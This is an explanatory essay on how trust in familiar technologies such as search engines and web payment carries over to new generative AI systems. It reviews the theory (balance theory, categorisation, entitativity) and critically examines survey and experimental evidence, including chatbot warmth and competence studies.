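# How trust in familiar technologies carries over to new AI systems

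## What trust, competence trust and affective trust mean

Trust transfer is the process by which people base their trust in something unfamiliar on their trust in something familiar that they see as connected to it. The idea comes from research on marketing and online shopping. Researchers now use it to explain how people approach generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or speech on request. People using such a system for the first time have no experience of its successes and mistakes, so any trust they have in it must come from elsewhere.

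Suppose a self-employed translator who works from her flat wants to know whether she can deduct part of the rent from her taxable income. Her phone has a chatbot she has never used, made by the company whose search engine she has used daily for years. If she copies the chatbot's answer into her tax return and it is wrong, she could lose the deduction or face a penalty. Any trust she has in the chatbot at this point is initial trust, which is trust in a system before any direct experience of it. If some of that trust comes from her trust in the search engine, the search engine is the source and the chatbot is the target. The phone, the internet and the company could also be sources.

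Trust transfers from a search engine to a chatbot when a user would trust the chatbot less if she trusted the search engine less. Transfer also requires her to perceive a connection between the two. Psychologists use the term "entitativity" for how far people perceive separate things as one unit. Trusting both products isn't enough to show transfer, because she may have a high propensity to trust, which is a general readiness to trust, whatever the object. She would then also trust a chatbot from a company she had never heard of.

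### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The usual definitions of trust come from research on people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do a particular thing, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) defined it as how far a person is confident in, and willing to act on, another's words, actions and decisions. Both definitions combine an expectation with a willingness. Applied to technology, trust is the willingness to depend on something whose failure would leave you worse off, based on positive expectations of it. The translator needs almost no trust in the chatbot to ask it for a limerick, because a bad one would do her little harm.

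Reliance is the act of depending on a system, and it can happen with or without trust. Suppose a taxpayer's return is due at midnight and her accountant is on holiday. She may copy in a chatbot's answer while doubting it, which is reliance without trust. Or she may be willing to depend on the chatbot but never do so, because her accountant answered the question last week, which is trust without reliance. In a middle case, common with chatbots, she asks the question and then checks the answer line by line against the tax office's guidance, so she uses the chatbot but depends on it very little.

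Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves trust, which depends, for instance, on how often its tax answers are right and whether it warns her when a rule is unclear. People may distrust a chatbot that is excellent on tax law, or fully trust one that is poor at it. But psychologists often use the same word for the truster's own judgment. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review by Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), treats trustworthiness as something that derives from the truster's evaluation. "Perceived trustworthiness" is a clearer name for that judgment. The translator's years with the search engine may raise the chatbot's perceived trustworthiness a good deal, but they don't change how accurate it is on rent deductions.

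### Competence trust and affective trust

McAllister proposed dividing trust into two kinds according to what it rests on, and most later work has adopted this division. He surveyed 194 managers and professionals, recruited through an executive business degree in southern California, about specific colleagues. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability. To measure it, he had respondents rate statements such as that they saw no reason to doubt the colleague's competence, given his or her track record. Affect-based trust rests on an emotional bond, with care and concern that each person believes the other returns. One statement used to measure it was that both would feel a sense of loss if one of them were transferred.

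Glikson and Woolley's 2020 review of research on trust in AI applied the same division to machines, calling the two kinds cognitive trust and emotional trust. Later papers have used "cognitive", "cognition-based" and "competence" for the first, and "emotional", "affect-based" and "affective" for the second. The plainest terms are competence trust and affective trust. Competence trust is based on judging that a system is able and reliable. Affective trust is based on feelings towards the system, such as warmth, comfort or attachment, which human-like features can encourage. The translator has competence trust if she thinks a firm that finds the right web page so dependably will also get the tax rule right. She has affective trust if the familiar logo and friendly tone put her at ease.

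McAllister's notion of returned care does not apply when someone first uses a piece of software, because they have no relationship with it yet, though they may already like it or feel comfortable with it. Aquilino and colleagues hypothesize that affective trust matters more for systems that seem human and that people use regularly, while competence trust matters more where the stakes are high, as with medical AI or self-driving cars. Some uses fit both categories, such as asking a chatty assistant a tax question.

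Benevolence and integrity don't fit neatly into either competence trust or affective trust. In Mayer's model, perceived trustworthiness consists of three judgments about the other party: ability (whether it can do the job), benevolence (whether it wishes you well) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles you accept). These judgments come before trust and are not kinds of it. Later researchers have classified benevolence and integrity in incompatible ways. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) cites one study of AI in healthcare that counted both as affective trust and another study that counted both as cognitive trust. In its own analysis of how people rated AI and human agents, honesty and fairness grouped with competence, while caring and empathy formed the affective group. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues,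 2025) found that benevolence and integrity formed a separate factor in its questionnaire, the Human-AI Trust Scale.

Researchers even use nearly identical questionnaire items to measure different kinds of trust. McAllister's affect-based items include one about being able to talk freely to a colleague and knowing that he or she will want to listen. Sun and colleagues use nearly the same item about AI to measure benevolence and integrity. Their affective items include "My needs and desires are very important to AI", which measured benevolence in an older questionnaire by Mayer and Davis that asked about a person instead of AI. So a finding about "affective trust" may be partly a finding about perceived good intentions, and the only way to tell is to look at the items.

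### How researchers measure trust

Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, distinguish a tradition that treats trust as behaviour, such as choosing to cooperate in a game, from one that treats it as a psychological state made up of expectations, intentions and feelings. Studies of technology have drawn on both.

Researchers in the second tradition mostly use agreement scales. Respondents rate how much they agree with each statement, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researcher combines the ratings into a score. McAllister used six statements for cognition-based trust and five for affect-based trust. Shang and colleagues instead asked people to place an agent between pairs of opposite adjectives, such as unreliable and reliable or apathetic and empathetic. This format reduces the distortion from respondents who tend to agree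 with any statement.

A behavioural measure would record whether the translator enters the chatbot's figure in her return, or how long she spends checking it. This avoids the gap between what people report and what they do, but it measures reliance, which would result from the midnight deadline as well as from trust. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, found that experiments often do not build a definition of trust into their design, which makes results hard to compare across studies and sometimes leads to overclaiming. Aquilino and colleagues found similar variation in questionnaires. The 45 studies they reviewed, which all measured trust in AI with more than one question, used diverse definitions and scales for systems ranging from shopping chatbots to medical tools, so the same score in two of them may not mean the same thing.

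Agreement scales may not separate competence trust from affective trust at all. In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) asked 31 experts to sort the items of common trust scales into cognitive, affective or other. Only 43% of the ratings for McAllister's five affect-based items were "affective", while 74% of those for his cognition-based items were "cognitive". They also pooled 106 studies of trust at work and found that cognitive and affective trust scores correlate at .69 for trust in co-workers and .77 for trust in leaders, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Both kinds of trust were about equally related to outcomes such as job performance. They concluded that the two are too similar to treat as distinct, and that "affect-based" scales mostly record judgments about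 the relationship.

Ratings of AI show the same overlap. Shang and colleagues found a correlation of .78 between their cognitive and affective factors. In a small follow-up, 44 people read two chatbots' replies to a user who felt lonely. The first chatbot's replies were written to inspire affective trust, and the second's were written not to. The first chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on the affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale, although the researchers had meant to vary only affective trust.

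McAllister's data fitted a model with two kinds of trust significantly better than a model that merged them, and several later studies had similar results. Legood and colleagues' review includes a study of teams by Webber, which found a single kind of trust three weeks after the teams formed and two kinds five weeks later. If trust in software develops in the same way, a person who has never used a chatbot may have only a general impression of it, and a questionnaire that reports two scores for her may be measuring that one impression twice. In an experiment on negotiation, however, affect-based trust formed quickly and cognition-based trust built up over the course of the exchange. The distinction is still useful for describing why someone trusts, but high scores on both scales are weak evidence of two separate processes.

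### How to read a path coefficient

Many studies of trust transfer report their main result as a path coefficient. The researcher draws a diagram of variables connected by arrows, and a path coefficient is a statistical estimate of the strength of one arrow, holding constant the other variables with arrows to the same outcome. Standardised coefficients are expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average.

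In McAllister's study, the path from cognition-based trust to affect-based trust was .63. On the 7-point scale, cognition-based trust averaged 5.43 with a standard deviation of 1.29, and affect-based trust averaged 4.71 with a standard deviation of 1.47. If a manager's cognition-based trust in a colleague is 6.72, one standard deviation above average, the model predicts that the manager's affect-based trust will be 0.63 standard deviations above average. That is about 0.93 points (0.63 × 1.47), which gives a score of 5.64. The conversion to points is approximate because the model estimates the path between underlying variables, while the standard deviations belong to the raw scores. The prediction is an average over many managers, and any one of them may be far from it.

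We can't tell from the number whether cognition-based trust leads to affect-based trust or the reverse. McAllister modelled cognition-based trust as the cause on theoretical grounds and did not test the reverse, though he thought that affect could come to shape beliefs about competence as a relationship matures. Both scores also came from the same person filling in the same survey, which tends to inflate the link between them. The same caution applies to a statistical path from trust in a search engine to trust in a chatbot. People with a high propensity to trust will also rate both highly, so the path will be positive even if no trust has transferred, unless the study controls for propensity.

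### The claim about generative AI

In October 2025, Sun and colleagues argued that trust in familiar infrastructure such as the internet, devices such as smartphones and earlier applications such as search engines can carry over to generative AI, affecting how willing people are to rely on it before they have used it. They argued that this transfer can involve both competence trust and affective trust, and that it is stronger when tasks are similar. Task similarity here means how alike two tasks seem to the person judging whether a system can do them. To the translator, asking a chatbot for a tax rule may seem much like finding the rule with a search engine, but having the chatbot fill in the whole return may not.

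The paper makes this claim in its theoretical section and supports it with citations. Its own surveys, of about 3,000 people in China and the United States, tested the structure of a questionnaire and did not measure trust transfer. The second survey excluded people who said they had never used generative AI, the people whose trust would have been initial trust.

The studies that Sun and colleagues cite looked at other technologies. They cite Stewart's 2003 work on websites, among others, for transfer itself, Gong and colleagues' 2020 study of payment services that moved from the web to the phone for the two routes, and Soh and colleagues' 2019 study of robots and self-driving cars for task similarity. Each part of the claim could therefore be true or false independently of the others. For example, the translator's trust in the search engine might well carry over to the chatbot, but almost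 entirely through a judgment of the company's competence. Or it might carry over just as strongly when the task looks nothing like search.

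## How trust passes from a known source to an unknown target

A person who transfers trust starts with a source she already trusts. A cue, such as a logo, a web link or a recommendation, then connects that source to an unfamiliar target. She infers from the cue how the two are related, for example that one company made both. This leads her to form a belief about the target that makes her more willing to use it. In the translator's case, the source is the search engine and the cue is the company's name above the chat window. She infers that the company behind the search engine also made the chatbot, believes the chatbot will probably get the rent deduction right, and decides to use its figure.

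The process can stop at any step. She may not notice the name, or may assume the company licensed the chatbot from someone else. She may accept that the company made it but think finding web pages has little to do with tax law. Or she may believe the answer and still not use it, because the penalty for a mistake is too high.

Distrust can transfer in the same way. Stewart (1999), in *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, cites a study of cab drivers who distrusted passengers associated with neighbourhoods the drivers distrusted, even when the passengers were elsewhere. She also cites research on the clothing trade, where a mutual contact could lead two strangers to do business. Earlier researchers had observed transfer in such settings but had not looked closely at why it happens. Stewart used two ideas from psychology, balance theory and categorisation, to explain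 it.

### Balance theory

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people prefer their attitudes to fit together. His *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization* (1946) described two kinds of relation. Sentiment relations are attitudes such as liking, admiring or valuing. Unit relations are connections such as owning, having made, being near or being similar. Either kind can be positive or negative. Three things are in balance if all three relations between them are positive, or if one is positive and two are negative. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, generalised the theory mathematically. In their version, a triangle of relations is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive.

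Suppose that the translator trusts the search engine (+) and that the search engine and the chatbot share a maker (+). If she distrusts the chatbot (−), the product is negative and the theory predicts tension. She can remove it by changing any one of the signs:

| Trust in search engine | Tie between the two | Trust in chatbot | Product | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | − | − | Unbalanced starting point |
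| + | + | + | + | She comes to trust the chatbot |
| − | + | − | + | She loses trust in the search engine |
| + | − | − | + | She decides the company didn't really make the chatbot |

Someone who has never used the chatbot has no opinion of it yet, so she doesn't start in the top row. Stewart proposed that transfer happens when a person forms this missing opinion and gives it the sign that balances the other two. She can make it a plus without giving up any contrary belief. Her trust in the source is at risk mainly when she already has some reason to doubt the target.

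The signs show the direction of the change, but not its size or what the person trusts the technology to do. The translator's trust in the search engine gets the same plus whether she relies on it for restaurant opening hours or for medical advice. The theory is also better read as predicting nothing where there is no tie. If a missing tie counted as a minus, the theory would absurdly predict that someone who trusts one company's search engine distrusts every chatbot made by anyone else.

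Heider called his grouping of unit relations a first approximation, and thought that unit relations, such as ownership, were often weaker than sentiment relations, such as liking. People want to own things they like more often than they come to like things they own. This suggests that a recommendation from a trusted company should increase trust in an unknown product more than common ownership alone. Stewart thought a web link could provide both kinds of relation, because it makes two organisations look as if they belong together and implies that one thinks well of the other. She expected advertising links to transfer less trust than unpaid ones, since they imply less regard.

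### Categorisation

On the categorisation account, a person groups the target with the source and judges it by what she believes and feels about things of that kind. The translator may think of the chatbot as another of that company's products, which she has found accurate and pleasant to use, and expect it to be accurate and pleasant too. Because a category includes specific beliefs as well as a positive or negative feeling, she might also expect the chatbot to show her advertisements.

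People tend to overestimate how typical a thing is of its category, and Stewart argued that this tendency should be stronger in small categories. For example, two members of a fraternity seem to have more in common than two students at the same university. She therefore predicted that a site's only link would transfer more trust than one link in a list of a hundred.

Trust should also transfer more readily to a target that fits the category well. In research on stereotypes, Lambert (2004) describes typicality as a "gatekeeper" because people apply their expectations about a group more readily to a member who seems a good example of it. By analogy, a chatbot that answers with a list of web pages should inherit more trust from a search engine than one that chats about the user's weekend.

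Balance theory and categorisation both predict that a tie to a trusted source will raise trust in an unknown target, so finding this effect doesn't show which is right. Balance theory also allows trust in the source to fall, whereas placing a new item in a category needn't change anyone's opinion of the items already there. Categorisation implies that it matters how well the target fits the category, which balance theory's three signs leave out.

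How much trust transfers may also depend on why a person trusts the source. Stewart suggested that trust based on calculating the other party's costs and benefits would transfer less easily, because that party's associates may not face the same costs and benefits. For example, if the translator trusts the search engine because poor results would lose the company advertising revenue, that reason does not apply to a chatbot that carries no advertising.

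### Being tied and being alike

Balance theory requires a tie between source and target, and categorisation requires a reason to group them together. By 2002 Stewart was describing both in terms of entitativity, or perceived unity, a term the psychologist Donald Campbell introduced in 1958. In *Varieties of Groups and the Perception of Group Entitativity*, Lickel, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) asked people in the United States and Poland to rate 40 groups. Participants saw intimate groups, such as families, and task groups, such as committees, as more unified than social categories and loose associations, such as the people in a queue at a bank.

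Entitativity, the degree to which a group is seen as a single unit, affects how people generalise from one member to another. In three experiments reported in *Perceived Entitativity, Stereotype Formation and the Interchangeability of Group Members* (Crawford, Sherman and Hamilton, 2002), people learned about the behaviour of individual group members. They more readily applied a trait inferred from one member's behaviour to the other members when the group was tightly connected, and drew stronger conclusions about the individual who had acted when it was loosely connected.

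Being similar is different from forming a unit. Two rival search engines may look and work almost the same, but no one thinks of them as a unit. A supermarket and the bank it owns do form one, though selling vegetables and lending money have little in common. If trust passes through ties, the bank should gain from the supermarket's good reputation, while a search engine should gain little from its rival's.

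Similarity and entitativity often go together, since things that resemble each other are easier to see as a unit. Stewart measured entitativity with two scales, one for perceived similarity and one for perceived interaction, meaning how far two organisations seem to do business with each other. A finding about "entitativity" in this literature could therefore come from either scale. Neither scale measures task similarity, which concerns the jobs that two systems do. People may also see things as a unit without having an existing category for them. Stewart and Malaga (2003), in *Links Are Everywhere*, give the example of companies in an alliance.

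### Stewart's experiments with web links

In 1999 Stewart planned an experiment in which people would shop for a laptop. They would first read pages modelled on the website of a trusted organisation, such as a computer magazine, with no link, one link or several links to invented vendors. They would then visit a vendor's site, either with or without a picture of a building as a sign that the company also did business off the web. She planned to recruit at least 180 people across the six resulting groups.

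*Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) reported that a link from one organisation's website to another's made people more likely to think that the two organisations had a business relationship and were similar. Both perceptions were associated with stronger beliefs that the linked site was competent, benevolent, honest and predictable. These trusting beliefs were in turn associated with a stronger intention to buy.

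The picture of the building also raised people's intention to buy. Stewart attributed this to institution-based trust, which is trust in the laws and customs that surround ordinary shops. In 1999 most people had no settled idea of what a normal web purchase looked like, and a building suggested that the seller was also part of the physical commerce they knew.

*An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) reports a pretest that closely followed the same method and had 114 usable responses. Participants saw a link labelled as leading to a partner, a link labelled as leading to an advertiser, or no link. Those who saw either link scored 7.59 points higher on perceived interaction than those who saw none, but only 0.82 points higher on perceived similarity, a difference that could easily be chance. Partner links scored higher than advertising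 links by 1.80 points on interaction and 2.30 on similarity.

In the same pretest, the path coefficient from perceived interaction to trusting beliefs about the unknown vendor was 0.21, and from trusting beliefs to intention to buy it was 0.29. If these are standardized, as is usual, a person who perceived one standard deviation more interaction would have an intention to buy about 0.06 standard deviations higher through trusting beliefs (0.21 × 0.29), which is a small effect. Even a link that raised perceived interaction by two standard deviations would add only about 0.12.

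The path from perceived similarity to trusting beliefs was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. This conflicts with the 2003 result, in which similarity did predict trust. The pretest may have been too small to detect the effect. But a link from a magazine to a laptop shop could also suggest that they do business together without suggesting that they are alike. Perceived interaction predicted trust in both studies and similarity in only one, so the evidence for interaction is stronger.

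Stewart and Zhang assigned people to the links at random, so we can be fairly confident that a link changes how people see the relation between two organisations. The evidence that this perceived relation then affects trust is weaker, because they asked about trust in each site right after people had viewed it, but asked about the relation only once people had seen both. Someone who liked the vendor might afterwards have judged it closer to the respected magazine, as balance theory itself would predict.

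These experiments also varied the link but always used a highly trustworthy magazine. Transfer implies that a link from a less trusted magazine would have helped less, and showing that requires an experiment that varies how trustworthy the source is.

### What the source can lose

If trust in a maker can raise the translator's trust in its chatbot, the chatbot might also lower her trust in the maker. Stewart and Zhang set out two competing predictions. One was that people form an impression from whichever site they see first and interpret the other to match, so a trusted site would lose trust if people reached it through a link from an unknown one. The other was that trust passes from the known site to the unknown one, whichever way the link points.

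In an experiment published in 2006, Stewart measured trust in both of the linked organisations. When people inferred a relationship from the link, they trusted the less reputable organisation more and the more reputable one less. The size of both effects depended on the reputation of the organisation that sent the link. This is what we would expect if people form a joint impression of the pair. For example, someone who would rate one company 6 out of 7 and the other 3 might form a joint impression of about 4.5, then move both ratings towards it.

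In this experiment, it made no difference whether the link was labelled as an advertisement or as a link to a partner, although the labels had changed people's perceptions in the pretest. So a label may not protect a reputable company. If the same is true of software, calling a chatbot "experimental" might do little to protect the search engine beside it. A carmaker that puts its badge next to that of an AI company faces a similar risk.

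People can judge the better-known company differently when links appear in lists. Stewart and Malaga asked people to assess a travel company's website as part of choosing a holiday package. The company was either well known or fictitious. Its link appeared either alone, in a list of well-known firms such as Travelocity and Southwest Airlines, or in a list of fictitious ones. The researchers described each list either as companies that worked together or as a random selection. Unlike the laptop experiments, this design varies the source.

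Their pilot had 52 participants, whose average age was 21. Trust in the fictitious company averaged 53.56 when it was listed among well-known firms, 48.89 when it appeared alone and 45.57 when it was listed among other fictitious firms. The familiarity of the list had a significant effect overall, but no two of these averages differed significantly. Trust in the well-known company did not change detectably. Describing the firms as working together also made no detectable difference, which counts against the entitativity account. But the design had ten conditions, with about five people in each, so the pilot could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

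*Contrast and Assimilation Effects on Consumers' Trust in Internet Companies* (Stewart and Malaga, 2009) reports a later experiment with clearer results. An unfamiliar company again gained trust from appearing among familiar ones. But a familiar company could also gain trust from appearing among unfamiliar ones, at least with people who had little experience of the internet, whereas in the 2006 experiment it lost trust.

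Bless and Schwarz (2010) offer a model of judgment that could reconcile the two findings. People can include information about the surroundings in their impression of the thing they are judging, which pulls their judgment towards the surroundings (assimilation), or use it as a standard of comparison, which pushes their judgment away from them (contrast). A link from one company to another suggests a relationship, so people may merge their impressions of the two. A list of competitors suggests a choice, and a known name looks better beside unfamiliar ones.

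If this is right, the same chatbot could raise or lower trust in its maker, depending on where people encounter it. A chatbot built into the company's search page is clearly part of the same unit as the search engine, just as a phone payment service is part of the same unit as the web service it grew out of when they share a name. Doubts about the chatbot could then spread to the search engine. In an app store, where the chatbot appears among a dozen from unknown firms, the company might seem more trustworthy by comparison.

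## The competence route and the affect route

Someone who has paid her bills through a company's website for years may trust its new phone app before she opens it. That trust could form in two ways. On the competence route, she reasons that the company moves money reliably and that the app does the same job with the same system. On the affect route, she feels at ease with the app because she is at ease with the website, without making any inference about whether the app will work.

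### How each route works

The competence route depends on a chain of beliefs. The translator believes that the search engine works, has some idea why, and thinks the same reason applies to the chatbot. The reason could be a shared function, shared parts or a shared maker. For example, she may think the search engine finds the right tax page because the company keeps a huge index of the web, and assume that the chatbot uses the same index. However good the search engine is, her inference fails if the chatbot answers without searching, because the index then doesn't make its answers more accurate.

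Wang, Shen and Sun (2013), in *Transition of electronic word-of-mouth services from web to mobile context*, studied Dianping, a Chinese restaurant review website that had extended its service to phones. Its users had weak grounds for this kind of inference. Phones at the time had small screens, weak processors and unreliable connections, so a company that ran a good website might still run a poor mobile service. The mobile service also used people's locations, which raised worries about privacy and disguised advertising that a good record on the web did little to settle. Among 235 users, those who trusted the website more also trusted the mobile service more, as did those who saw the two as consistent in function and those who saw them as a unit.

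Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2015) describe a plausible mechanism for the affect route in *Cognitive Trust, Emotional Trust and the Value-Based Acceptance Model in Mobile Payment*. In affect generalization, a feeling about one part of a thing spreads to the whole and then influences other judgments of it. People also pay more attention to information that fits how they already feel. Zhang and colleagues used this to explain why people who feel comfortable with mobile payment see more value in it. The same mechanism could carry comfort from one product to another. For example, the translator sees the familiar logo, feels the ease she associates with searching, and then notices the chatbot's clear layout more than its missing references.

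Affective trust can arise without being transferred from a source. Legood and colleagues argue that it should include trust that results from a passing mood. If the translator trusts the chatbot a little more because she has just had good news from a client, the added trust is affective but hasn't transferred from the search engine.

The routes can also feed each other. A service usually feels comfortable partly because it has worked, and a person who feels comfortable may conclude that the service must be competent. This means that we can't identify the route just by asking whether she ends up with competence trust or affective trust in the chatbot. It is more informative to see what changes her trust:

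| What the translator learns or notices | If trust came by the competence route | If trust came by the affect route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot uses the search engine's index | Rises | Changes little |
| The chatbot has the search engine's colours and tone, but she doesn't know who made it | Changes little | Rises |
| The search engine has been showing out-of-date tax rules | Falls | Changes little, unless she is annoyed |
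| A redesign makes the search engine unpleasant to use but no less accurate | Changes little | Falls |
| Another company built the chatbot and only licensed the name | Falls | Changes little while the look stays the same |

These are predictions from the two descriptions, and real events are often less clear-cut than the table's rows. If the company leaked its users' search histories, the translator might both doubt its engineers and feel uneasy whenever she saw its logo. The case in the last row is probably the most useful test, because it removes the reason for the inference but leaves the familiar feeling in place.

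### The mobile payment surveys

The main evidence that both kinds of trust transfer comes from *What drives trust transfer from web to mobile payment services?* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an online survey of 491 people about web and mobile payment. People with more competence trust in web payment also had more in mobile payment, and the same held for affective trust. People with more of either kind of trust in mobile payment had a stronger intention to use it.

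Entitativity, or how far people saw the two services as one unit, had two effects in their model. It went with higher trust of both kinds in mobile payment, and it strengthened the link between trust in the source and trust in the target. The difference is easier to see in an equation. With all three variables in standard deviations from their averages, and with coefficients invented for the purpose, the model might be:

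trust in app = 0.3 × trust in website + 0.2 × perceived unity + 0.1 × (trust in website × perceived unity)

The 0.2 means that a person with average trust in the website trusts the app more if she sees the two as a unit. The 0.1 means that her trust in the website also matters more if she sees them that way. Each extra standard deviation of trust in the website adds 0.4 to her trust in the app (0.3 + 0.1) if her perceived unity is one standard deviation above average, but only 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1) if it is one standard deviation below.

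The second effect is the better evidence for transfer. If trust transfers from a service to its app, a closer tie between the two should transfer more of it, and more distrust as well. Wang and colleagues similarly reasoned that a close tie to a website people distrust might lower their trust in the mobile version. People might also trust an app more because it looks like part of an established service, but that increase wouldn't depend on what they think of the service.

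In an earlier paper, *The Effects of Cognitive and Emotional Trust on Mobile Payment Adoption*, the same group (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 273 people and compared how much the two kinds of trust mattered for adoption. Both kinds again carried over from web payment, but affective trust in mobile payment had a much stronger effect than competence trust on intention to use it. This would suggest that companies should worry more about whether a new service feels comfortable than about whether people think it works.

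I would be cautious about that conclusion, but let me put the reason in numbers.

 

Zhang and colleagues' 2015 paper has the same four authors and the same number of respondents, so it probably reports the same survey. The respondents were a convenience sample of students and staff at a Chinese university, 82% of them aged 21 to 30. In this version of the model, trust affects four kinds of perceived value, which in turn affect intention to use. The path coefficients were:

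| Perceived value | From competence trust | From affective trust | To intention to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional (useful, quick) | .31 | .35 | .55 |
| Emotional (fun, enjoyable) | .17 | .60 | .25 |
| Price | .20 | .36 | .13 |
| Social | .22 | .30 | −.04 |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives about .38 for affective trust and .23 for competence trust. About three quarters of that gap comes from the emotional value row, where people who said they felt content using the service also said they enjoyed it. Those questions are so alike that a strong link is not surprising. For functional value, which mattered most for intention, the two kinds of trust had almost the same effect.

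The trust questions overlap too. One competence item was about whether mobile payment provides "safe" financial services, and one affective item was about whether the respondent feels "secure" using it. The two trust scores correlated at .75, and their simple correlations with intention to use were close, at .61 for competence trust and .68 for affective trust. The survey supports the view that comfort matters for adoption, but it is weak evidence that comfort matters far more than competence.

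*Spillover effects from web to mobile payment services* (2019) reports a survey of 552 people. Competence trust and affective trust in web payment, and perceived similarity and a perceived business tie between the two services, were all associated with a higher perceived value of mobile payment, and through it with a stronger intention to use mobile payment. This fits the idea that people's opinion of a familiar service affects how they see its successor. But the survey did not measure trust in mobile payment, and a person can think an app would be valuable without being willing to depend on it, so the result is only indirect evidence of trust transfer.

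*Category based or piecemeal based processing*, which also had 552 respondents and may draw on the same survey, found a direct link from entitativity to intention to use. Some people may therefore adopt the new service simply because it belongs with the old one, without first judging how well it performs.

### Why a one-time survey can't establish transfer

All these surveys found the correlations that transfer would produce. Three other explanations would produce them too.

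A trusting temperament can make trust in two technologies correlate even when no trust carries over from one to the other. Suppose propensity to trust correlates at .6 with trust in web payment and at .6 with trust in mobile payment, and nothing else connects the two. Trust in web payment will then correlate with trust in mobile payment at .36 (.6 × .6).

Using the same questionnaire for both measures adds to this, as it did in McAllister's study, partly because many people try to be consistent with their earlier answers.

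Trust in a new technology can also influence trust in the familiar one. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding mobile payment users' continuance intention*, found that trust in online payment, similarity and entitativity all predicted trust in mobile payment. But their 219 respondents already used mobile payment, so their trust in it was no longer initial trust. Good experiences with mobile payment might also have increased their trust in online payment.

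Temperament alone doesn't easily explain why the link was stronger among people who saw the two services as a unit. People who think of the website and the app as one service may have a single opinion of it and report it twice, which could explain the difference. Whether this counts as transfer depends partly on the definition, but we can learn little from it about trust in a chatbot that people see as a different product from the search engine.

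Showing that there are two routes is harder still. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, competence trust and affective trust in mobile payment correlated at .75. If they correlated that strongly within both a website and an app, and trust passed from the website to the app only through competence, with a coefficient of .5, affective trust in the two services would correlate at about .28 (.75 × .5 × .75), even though no feeling had transferred. A model with only a competence-to-competence path and an affect-to-affect path could therefore make it appear that both kinds of trust transfer. A fairer test would also include the paths from competence trust in the source to affective trust in the target, and from affective trust in the source to competence trust in the target.

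An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers could have people use an invented payment website for a week, randomly assigning some to a version that makes errors and others to one that is accurate but unpleasant to use. They would then show everyone an app they had never used and tell each person that either the same company or an unrelated one made it. Before opening the app, participants would rate both kinds of trust and decide how much of their own money to put through it.

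Suppose the errors lower trust in the same company's app by 0.8 points and trust in the unrelated app by 0.2. The 0.2 reflects a general loss of confidence in payment apps, and the remaining 0.6 is transfer. Random assignment spreads trusting people evenly across the groups, and trust in the app can't affect how people react to the website's errors because they haven't seen the app yet. If the errors mainly lowered competence trust in the app while the unpleasant design mainly lowered affective trust, that would be good evidence for separate competence and affect routes.

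When an experiment is impractical, researchers could measure trust in a company's existing products before it launches a new one, then follow the same people afterwards. This would establish that trust in the existing products came first, though a news story could still change both opinions at once. A one-time survey would be more informative if it also asked about an unrelated product, since people who are trusting by temperament should trust that product more too.

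### Competence and warmth in conversational AI

Experiments with chatbots have tested whether competence and warmth affect trust differently. They vary the chatbot rather than a familiar technology, so they can't show whether trust carries over from one to the other. But they do help us judge whether the two routes would have different results.

Shang and colleagues began their adjective scale with 33 pairs from older trust questionnaires. In their study, 151 people used the pairs to rate human and AI agents in short written scenarios. The researchers then kept 18 pairs for competence trust and nine for affective trust. They dropped the other six, including "insincere–sincere" and "unpleasant–likable", mostly because these didn't belong clearly to one kind of trust. Dropping them makes the two scores easier to tell apart, but it also removes some qualities that people may not separate into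 competence and affect in practice.

In an experiment using the scale, 168 people read two ChatGPT-generated conversations, one about a Wi-Fi problem and one about a conflict between people. Competence cues and affective cues in the replies were each either high or low. Competence cues on their own raised general trust by an estimated 2.7 points on a seven-point scale, and affective cues on their own raised it by 1.7. When the replies already seemed competent, adding affective cues made little difference. If this held for initial trust, a friendly manner would matter most for a chatbot whose abilities people doubt.

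A more recent experiment didn't reproduce that pattern. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, mostly young adults, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of warmth depended on competence.

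Participants' ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose by 2.8 points between the extremes, and their ratings of its competence by 3.0, so the difference in size isn't because the researchers varied warmth less. Most of the gain in trust came between the minimal and medium levels, so a chatbot that is already fairly friendly may gain little from being friendlier. Each cue also raised ratings of the other trait, with the more competent versions rated 0.9 points warmer and the warmer versions 0.4 points more competent.

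*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured the two kinds of trust separately, with questions adapted from the same earlier work as the affective items in Zhang and colleagues' payment survey. The 407 participants read about a fictional city threatened by floods and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. They then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant added greetings, praise and emojis for some participants, and for some it explained its points through their work or hobbies.

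People noticed the added warmth, but it had no detectable effect on affective or competence trust. One likely reason is that the neutral assistant already scored 4.49 out of 7 for warmth. Explanations that drew on familiar subjects didn't raise trust either, which is weak evidence against the idea that any familiarity makes a system seem trustworthy.

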